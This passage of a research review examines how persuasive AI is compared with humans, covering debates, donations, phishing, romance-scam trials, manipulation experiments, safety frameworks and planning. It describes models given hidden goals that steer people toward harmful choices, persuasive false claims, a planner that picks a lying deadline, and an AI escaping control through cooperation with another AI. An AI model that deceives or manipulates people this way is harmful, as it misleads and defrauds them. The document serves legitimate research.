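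The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a chance to learn from the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they were only 1.0 pp more persuasive, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5 pp). Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 pp behind and were now 4.1 pp behind. (The 4.6 pp in the table comes from pooling three experiments.)

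The human results partly support the sceptics' doubt that anyone has an extraordinary talent for persuasion. World-class debaters moved people only 3.6 pp further than random online workers did, and individuals within each group differed very little. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, moved people an estimated 9.9 pp, but the AI models averaged 13.9 pp in the same two experiments. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

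In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked participants to give part or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 in earlier campaigns. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pp more of the bonus than the control group, or about 7p. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pp more than the control group. In the paper's first version, the AI's lead over the canvassers was 10.8 pp, the figure Clark reported in June. In the revised version, it is 14.7 pp.

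Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might have done better than debaters. Every persuader was also a stranger to the person they talked to. People often change their minds because of someone they already know and trust, and the experiments can't show whether an AI could be as persuasive as a friend or a family doctor.

### Better insight or more words?

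The AI models might have won because they understood people better, or because they produced more text. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models began almost instantly and wrote about 294 words.

To test how much this mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI models to human length and speed. These models averaged 55 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. Their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to about zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6 pp). The conversations had as many turns as before, so the drop wasn't caused by people leaving sooner.

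The extra words were mostly facts, or things that looked like facts. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Participants' ratings were consistent with this, since slowing the models down reduced how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points, but how well understood they felt by only about 7.

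The models' lead seems to come mostly from how much they produce. Trying to understand the listener gave persuaders little benefit. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. The researchers chose the models' strategy, telling them to provide information because earlier research had found that this worked best.

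But even at human speed, with the same number of words, the models roughly tied with some of the best debaters in the world, on topics those debaters had chosen and been paid to research for about 16 hours. Normally, the models used five times as many words as the debaters.

It is also unclear why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or listeners might take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. More claims might also raise the chance of including one that a given listener finds convincing. That would make persuasion more like searching for software flaws than it first appears, because a system that can easily try many arguments needs less insight to find one that works. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so some other feature of longer, faster replies may have contributed.

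An AI's advantage in output is still real, since nobody outside an experiment will force it to type slowly, but it may be easier to reduce. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for an answer, whereas a real campaign could give its staff prepared replies. The advantage might also be smaller in a spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second.

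### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people answered, between five and ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the participants gave away.

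An effect of 1.9 percentage points is small, but it is surprising that a 14-minute chat with a stranger had any measurable effect after so long. This persistence suggests that at least some participants had changed their minds and weren't just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the follow-up wasn't preregistered. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would get tired of them.

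How much the decay matters depends on the persuader's goal. A government that wanted lasting support for a policy would have to keep persuading people. But a campaign could hold its conversations in the week before an election, and a fraudster only needs the victim to believe the story until the money is gone.

### A prediction about self-interest

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They expect this especially when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that persuasion has a high "irreducible error", meaning that the outcome is partly random in ways no persuader can control, and that trained people are already close to the best anyone can do.

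To count against this prediction, a result must show an AI persuading people to do something that is bad for them, not just to express an opinion. The AI must also beat trained human persuaders by a margin that matters.

The attitude experiments fail the first of these conditions. People lose nothing by telling a researcher that they now agree with a policy, and the policy may even be good for them. The donation experiments come closer, because an AI competing with professionals persuaded people to give up real money. But a pound is very little, and they had only just received it. Many people also give to charity without any persuasion and are glad they did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this complaint about earlier tests, some of which asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity.

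Hackenburg's results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained humans were close to the general limit of persuasion, AI could not have moved people's attitudes about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that self-interest is a different kind of obstacle. Hearing 37 claims about a policy may change the mind of someone who knows little about it, but no number of facts will make that person want to lose their savings.

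That answer depends on what "against their own self-interest" means. Hardly any fraud victims think they are acting against their interests; they think they are making a good investment or helping someone who loves them. The prediction is fairly safe if it covers only harm that victims recognise at the time, but that excludes most fraud. If it includes people who have been misled about where their interests lie, the ability to make false claims convincingly matters a great deal.

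Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants also seemed almost unable to tell the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Paying people to resist

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the prediction with a human comparison. Participants took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and earned money for correct ones. Some took it alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, so a quiz taker who believed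 a false argument earned less. Human persuaders earned more when they succeeded.

| Quiz takers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude misled quiz takers about twice as much as the humans did. It also persuaded them of the right answer more often, by 3.5 percentage points. The model was already fairly old when the study came out. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

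But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with no training, so this isn't the contest Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI most easily beat the group most like these workers. The stakes were also small, and the quiz takers often had no strong opinion for a persuader to overcome.

Claude also lost some of its lead during the quiz. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and dropped about one point with each further question, while the humans stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers remained very confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no similar drop with human persuaders.

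One explanation is that people noticed they were getting bad advice and became more careful. If so, an AI that repeatedly deceives the same person may lose much of its advantage, at least when the person has some way of checking. Quiz takers could check Claude's advice only against what they already knew, and someone who could call their bank or ask a colleague would be better able to catch a lie. But a careful deceiver could give good advice for months and lie once, whereas Claude had to argue for wrong answers whenever the experiment told it to.

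Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people agreed more often with persuaders who used them. The models in Hackenburg's study used fewer such words than the humans but were still more persuasive. Certainty may matter more in a quick quiz, where the listener has little else to judge by, than in a conversation about policy.

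### Experiments on manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports a much larger experiment, specifically on manipulation, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements, while a comparison group read cards that also argued for one side. In the investment task, for example, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus of about a dollar on that division.

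Gemini was much more effective than the cards in finance and somewhat more effective in policy. It did worst on health, where one version strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Talking to the model made people significantly more likely to commit money only in finance. A model's success at manipulation in one field therefore does not reliably predict its success in another. Results also differed between countries, with India standing out most.

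The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and gave the other only a hidden goal. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of these tactics, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. Yet the two were about equally successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the listener's surroundings were associated with more. The explicit instructions did help on some measures in finance and health.

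*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a smaller trial with a similar result. The 233 participants rated four options for dealing with a problem, talked to an AI agent, and rated the options again. Agents with hidden aims moved people's preferences towards harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Giving the agents a set of established psychological tactics made no further difference.

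If this pattern holds, a filter that detects guilt trips and false urgency will miss much of the danger, because a model that calmly recommends the wrong fund can do as much harm as one that frightens people into buying it.

Neither experiment tests the prediction, because neither included a human persuader. A trained salesperson with a hidden goal might have done as well as the AI. The participants were also in no real danger. Google DeepMind's funds and supplements were fictitious, and letting people lose their savings for an experiment would have been unethical.

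### Phishing

A phishing message is meant to trick its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away information such as a password. *Spear phishing* uses details about one person to make the trick more convincing. Studies of phishing are useful because some researchers send the messages to real inboxes and count who clicks. They are also the only studies here that compare AI with human experts at getting people to do something unwise.

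*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which emails that AI had researched and written alone did as well as emails by human experts, with 54% of recipients clicking a link in each case. The rate was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for the control emails. The experiment had only 101 people in four groups, so it could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. A later version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates, so they don't show how the models of 2026 would do.

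*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test at a large university in which 684 people received AI-written emails. 12.7% of recipients clicked the link and 5.1% entered data. The AI-written emails did about as well as human-written ones, and better for one of the three topics.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these ties. However, a single email gives an AI little chance to use the advantage it had over the debaters, because a 300-word message making a dozen claims would look odd coming from a colleague, and the sender doesn't get to answer questions.

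AI makes a bigger difference to the cost of phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* estimates that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues used people's email addresses to search the web for information about them, and sent test emails to about 7,700 people. Personalised messages got 2.4 times as many clicks, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work. Personalisation has always worked, but criminals used to save it for valuable targets because it took a person's time. AI makes it practical to use on everybody.

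Personal details can make an attacker's email more convincing, but they can also backfire. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails ranged from mentioning only the workplace to naming a colleague and a shared project. Each of the three steps up in detail made an email 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that someone would say they'd click by 28%, so all three steps together roughly doubled the odds. But details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious, so an attacker with poor information may do better to leave it out.

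Francia and colleagues also found that workers who said they wouldn't click on an email were more likely to choose deleting it over reporting it when it was more personal. This could weaken an organisation's defences, because reporting an email can protect everyone, not just the person who received it. But the workers knew the emails were fake, and their survey answers may differ from what they would do at work.

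### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends someone online, builds trust over weeks or months, and persuades them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether an AI could build that trust. Twenty-two volunteers chatted by text with two partners every day for a week, believing that both were human. One was human, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a phone app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%.

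Here the AI won without overwhelming people with facts. Its instructions called for informal messages of 10 to 30 words, and the software around it added typing errors and delays of several minutes. Volunteers sent it 70–80% of their messages and praised it as a good listener. One called its company "almost addictive". It may have had better judgement about what to say, or it may just have been more attentive than a person with other things to do. Either way, AI can have an advantage in some conversations without writing at inhuman speed.

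Still, the result is weak evidence against the prediction. The percentages represent about ten people versus four. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. Both apps were harmless, so the volunteers weren't acting against their interests.

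The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them victims of human trafficking. About 87% of the workforce in one operation did the scripted work of finding targets and gaining their trust. All 34 insiders in the later interviews reported using ChatGPT every day, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI.

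The gangs used their most skilled people for the last step, in which the victim hands over the money. Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue even if AI takes over the other steps, because the last one requires improvisation and a mistake can waste weeks of work. This is perhaps the best real-world evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the gangs have a strong incentive to use whatever works best. However, it is limited to the models of 2024 and 2025, and the gangs' managers may never have tried using AI for the last step.

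### Harm from ordinary chatbots

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events are already proving them wrong. It cites several suicides that people have linked to chatbots, including those of a 14-year-old and a Belgian man who had talked with one for some weeks. It also cites a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly encouraged by a chatbot on the companion app Replika.

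These cases involve far greater harm than any experiment could, and they are a good reason to take the influence of chatbots seriously. But they don't prove that the chatbots caused the harm. Some of the people may already have been in crisis, and nobody can know what they would have done without a chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so some would come to harm around the time they used one even if chatbots had no effect.

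The cases also don't compare AI with trained people. Human manipulators have talked others into terrible acts too, and the prediction is only that AI won't be much better at it. The reply also contains no evidence that these chatbots were pursuing a plan. They may have done harm by agreeing with whatever a distressed person said, which is dangerous but requires very little persuasive skill.

### Has the prediction failed?

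Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hasn't failed yet. AI beat trained people in the debates and the fundraising, but the targets weren't clearly acting against their own interests. The targets in the quiz did lose by being persuaded, but the human persuaders had no training. AI tied with experts at phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor could also argue that people in ordinary life have defences that participants in an online study lack. They can take a day to think, ask someone they trust, or refuse to continue, as the software maintainer did when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted.

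Their critics can reply that all the evidence of AI's limits comes from old models or from tasks that give AI little room to persuade, such as writing a single email. In long text conversations, AI has been more persuasive than every group of humans researchers have compared it with, mainly because it could produce more claims, which seem to persuade people whether or not they are true. A fraudster could use that ability as easily as a charity could. Someone misled by an AI adviser they trust, like the politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, wouldn't feel that they were acting against their own interests.

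The critics have the stronger argument about text conversations between strangers. Nobody has explained why AI's advantage in persuading people about policies and donations should disappear when the goal is to sell a bad investment. The advantage could well be smaller, because people are more careful with their savings than with their opinions. The prediction the critics dispute looks more secure when the victim has time and other people to consult.

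The prediction also has a loophole. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for "well-known but minor human limitations", such as limited patience. If slow typing and tiredness also count as minor, almost all of AI's lead over the debaters could be set aside, and the prediction might be consistent with any result. Its being correct in that sense would matter little in practice, since a tireless AI scammer could still take people's savings, even if a human with unlimited patience could have done the same.

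Even if AI were only as persuasive as skilled people, it would still be useful to a gang that could run a thousand expert-level conversations for the price of one. Whether AI is better than the best humans matters most when a plan depends on persuading one particular guard or official.

Researchers could test the prediction more directly, without hurting anyone, by repeating Liu's quiz with current models, larger prizes, and teams of trained persuaders with prepared notes in place of online workers. If the teams talked people out of as many right answers as the AI did, that would be the first direct support for the prediction. If the AI won by anything like its margin over the canvassers, the prediction would be hard to defend.

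## Do more capable models persuade better?

The models that beat debaters and canvassers were among the most capable of their time. But their developers had also trained them extensively to talk with people, so their success doesn't show that general capability made them persuasive. To separate the effects of capability and training, researchers have to give the same persuasive task to many models. They have usually compared models by size, which is easier to measure than general capability. Very weak models persuade hardly anyone, but among good models, size matters less than training and instructions.

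### Single messages

For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages about ten American political issues, then tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size shifted its readers' views by 5.8 percentage points.

Larger models were more persuasive, but each doubling of the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, added only about 0.9 percentage points. Going from one billion parameters to two billion therefore helped as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion, which is far more expensive. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

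The larger models seem to have been more persuasive because they did the assigned task more reliably. Some small models wrote garbled text, wandered off the topic or failed to argue for the side they had been given. The researchers scored each message on these points, and once they adjusted for the scores, size no longer made a significant difference. The best models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected little further gain from making models bigger. They noted, however, that they hadn't tried to train any model to be persuasive.

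### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested conversations as well. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 17 models. People rated their agreement with a political position before and after a chat of about nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written.

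To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open-weight models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters and gave them all the same *post-training*, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. They measured size by the amount of computation used in the original training.

They then tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was to train it on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a *reward model*, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the listener saw only the one the reward model rated highest.

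The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight approaches, such as telling stories or presenting facts. They gave some models personal information about the listener, including the reasons for the listener's opinion and, in later experiments, the listener's age and politics.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.19 |
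| GPT-4o from March 2025 in place of GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, with open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with companies' own chatbots | 0.63 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (may be chance) |
| Instruction to present facts, compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in their post-training. Matching the 3.50 pp gap between them through scale alone, at 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in training compute, would take 3.50 / 1.59 ≈ 2.2 tenfold increases, or about 160 times as much compute (10^2.2 ≈ 160). This estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the largest models in the experiment. The trend is also uncertain, and its 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13 pp gives a range of about 44 to 1,900 times as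 much compute.

Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 took an estimated five times as much computing to train as the newer GPT-4o but was less persuasive. But the experiments included only a few of these models, and each company trains its models differently, which could hide an effect of size.

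General capability could still matter for persuasion, because a model can become more capable without getting bigger. Developers also use post-training to improve models at maths, code and following instructions, so the newer GPT-4o may have become more persuasive partly by becoming more capable. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know what OpenAI changed. Extremely persuasive AI could still emerge, but probably not because models keep getting larger.

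The reward model is better evidence that persuasiveness can rise without much general capability. It raised the persuasive effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 pp to 9 pp, which at least matched the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could do something similar. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so a much more capable system was used to select the small model's output. The experiment doesn't show whether a small reward model would work as well.

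### Facts, true and false

As in the later contest with debaters, the models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling them to present facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction did, while telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values made them less persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

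The more persuasive settings were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 78% were accurate under most instructions, but only 62% when it was told to present facts. Its share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than the older GPT-4o's.

The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims. A model that has to find 25 claims for one conversation may well run out of true ones, and the false ones didn't seem to help it persuade people. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it was no more persuasive, though this test was rather weak because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

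More recent experiments cast doubt on whether facts work for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to seven newer models, which discussed the minimum wage or college fees for illegal immigrants. Altogether, 19,145 people took part. On average, the instruction made no difference. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. (These figures are changes in the share of people who took the model's side, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.)

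Conversations with more sources and numbers were also no more persuasive than others. The most persuasive conversations were those in which the model urged people to do something, such as call their state representative. But a model may suggest a call only once the listener has started to agree, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

### Persuasion and general scores

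Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. Their main evidence is that newer models beat campaign advertisements, while an older Claude model had only matched them. That fits their conclusion, but newer models also have different post-training. Differences in persuasiveness between models also did not follow general ability very closely. Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

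To compare persuasion with general capability directly, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave all fifteen of their models one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions, then averaged the results into a general score. The table gives the rank correlation between that score and the models' scores on each of the eight persuasion tests that produced reliable results.

| What the model had to do | Correlation with general score |
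|---|---|
| Win support for an opinion on a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Justify a choice between two arguments | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to be more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get a listener to say a secret word | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Con a listener into donating money | −0.04 |
| Make a listener believe a false answer | −0.57 |

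The negative correlation for false answers arose largely because the more capable models often declined to defend them. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused the task outright, but in 64% of its attempts it corrected the false answer instead of defending it. When it did defend the answer, the listener believed it 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If we count only the attempts in which a model defended the false answer, the more capable models did better on this test too.

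A general score is therefore a fair guide to which models can argue well when the models differ a lot in strength, but it seems much less useful for choosing between the best ones. Most tests put the smallest models near the bottom, but their rankings of the rest differed. Among the five leading models, the average correlation between pairs of persuasion tests was zero. Five models are too few to be sure of this, and none of the tests used real listeners.

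### Opinions and actions

Someone using AI to gain power would probably care more about what people do than about what they say they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026). In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on the petition's page. Talking to a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the September 2025 experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the March 2026 one.

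The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In 2025 the researchers tested 15 combinations of model and instructions, and found a correlation of only 0.05 between a combination's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. In 2026 they tested eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7 points.

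This may be because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Supporters who hadn't yet signed may have needed prompting to act rather than the facts that a doubter might need.

Persuasion may therefore be several skills, and a model that is very good at changing opinions may be no better than others at getting people to act. General capability may also not matter much for that, since the results were broadly similar for models as different as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

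But the experiments can't rule out a moderate relationship between the two effects. With only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation for a measure of opinion change to predict. AI has beaten human experts both at changing opinions and at raising money, so the two skills are probably not completely separate. People may also want more facts before they risk their savings or their job than before they sign a petition, which involves almost no effort or risk.

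### Persuasion and cyberattack in safety frameworks

In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Both frameworks still cover cyberattack.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model that reaches "high" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them even during development. The company has already had to apply this rule. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out "critical" skills in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

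OpenAI tracks an ability this closely only if it meets five criteria. The ability must offer a plausible route to harm, and the company must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people couldn't have caused in the same way without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

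OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. The company argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

The most obvious problem with persuasion is that it is hard to measure, since different tests rank the same models very differently. Persuasion may also fail the requirement for immediate or irreversible harm, because most of a chatbot's effect on opinions fades within months. However, an election campaign only needs the effect to last until election day.

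Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its list of abilities to research. The objection is fair because that list is partly for abilities the company can't yet measure rigorously. One item on the list, "long-range autonomy", still includes some persuasion. It covers a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, tricking people where necessary.

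New laws have since led OpenAI to partly cover persuasion again. OpenAI (2026) says it wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk alongside cyberattack, but it defines three levels for cyberattack and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

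Google DeepMind treats the two abilities more alike. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists manipulation next to cyberattack. But Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level "exploratory", so the two companies may be about equally unsure how to measure the danger.

Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers, makes sense for influence campaigns because they have to reach many people, which gives the company many chances to notice them. It would work less well against a model that only had to persuade one engineer. It could also miss a model that becomes more persuasive without anyone misusing it. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive and less accurate than the version before it, and a test before release could have detected both changes.

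## Is understanding the world the same as planning to change it?

Nobody can be very persuasive without a good idea of how people will respond, but a system could have that knowledge and never try to persuade anyone. In most stories about AI catastrophes, a system manipulates people or breaks into computers without anybody asking it to, so it needs some reason to use what it knows. Some researchers hope to build AI that understands the world very well and has no such reason. Others think the step from understanding to planning is too small for this to offer much protection.

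### The parts of a planner

A system that chooses actions for their effects needs a model of what each action would lead to, a value for each outcome, and a way to search for the best action. A formula combines them:

best action = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

- a is an action the system could take, such as sending a particular message.
- o is a possible outcome, such as a sale.
- P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes that action. The world model supplies it.
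- V(o) is the value the system places on the outcome.
- Σₒ means multiplying probability by value for every possible outcome and adding up the results, which gives the action's expected value.
- argmaxₐ means searching for the action with the highest expected value.

Only P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given action a, describes the world. Nobody could work out V(o), the value placed on that outcome, just by improving P(o | a). Even with a perfect weather forecast, we wouldn't know whether to hope for rain.

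Suppose a shop sells laptop warranties by text message, and its model gives these probabilities for one customer:

| Message | Buys | Asks a question | Doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description of the warranty | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Comparison with the cost of repairs | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| False claim that the offer ends tonight | 35% | 15% | 50% |

If an employee has already sent the plain description and wants to know what will happen, the model only predicts that the customer probably won't reply.

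To plan with the same model, the shop could give a sale a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0, then have a program send the message with the highest expected value. The expected values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, so the program sends the false deadline, although nobody told it to lie and its model of the customer hasn't changed. If the shop decides that a question is worth 0.6 of a sale, because people who ask often buy later, the expected values become 0.28, 0.47 and 0.44, and the program sends the comparison with repair costs instead.

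A system with a detailed model of people can also choose its outputs for accuracy. Suppose the shop penalises each forecast by the square of its error, counting a sale as 1 and no sale as 0. If the plain description leads to a sale 10% of the time, a forecast of 10% gets an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, while a forecast of 35% gets about 0.15. The system does best by reporting the true probability, and it gains nothing from making the sale.

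Real systems plan to different degrees. Grace describes a spectrum with a thermostat at one end. Further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows, and much further along is a system that would upgrade the house, buy research or build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. All these systems have the same goal, but they differ in how many actions they consider and how well they predict the results. A better world model can therefore make a planner more dangerous even if its goal stays the same.

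### Leaving people out of the model

One proposal is to build an AI with very little knowledge of people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", which would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which try to reveal what a model is computing, to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Its predictions, P(o | a), might be excellent for proteins but would be poor for people, so it would be much worse at tricking them.

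Another reason to avoid modelling people, according to Kumar and Garrabrant in *Thoughts on Human Models*, is that it makes an AI's work harder to check. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system. If it knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good to human inspectors probably is good. If it also knows what inspectors like, the design may look good to them without serving passengers well.

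They also worry that a programming mistake could more easily turn a system into a manipulator if it models people accurately, because such a system already has much of what it needs to manipulate them.

Unlike most safety proposals, this one would limit what an AI can do as well as what it is inclined to do. But it would probably do more to prevent persuasion than hacking. A STEM AI that learned to write and repair software would learn much of what an attacker needs to know. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a good psychological model also helps with hacking, because it helps to predict people's mistakes. Such a model surely helps with guessing passwords, but it helps less with finding a flaw that shows up when you run the program.

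Keeping a STEM AI from modeling people is also hard. Transit systems have human passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. A STEM AI might also build other AI systems that model people. Hubinger adds that a STEM AI couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, since that requires thinking about people, though the technology it produced might make those systems easier to build.

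Developers have trained today's leading models on enormous amounts of human writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests an alternative for narrower systems, in which a general AI without goals would write a specialist's training material and leave out expert knowledge of persuasion and hacking. The specialist could then be superhuman in its own field but unable to escape human control by itself. If the specialist had goals, though, it might cooperate with another AI that had the missing skills.

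### Keeping the model and leaving out the goals

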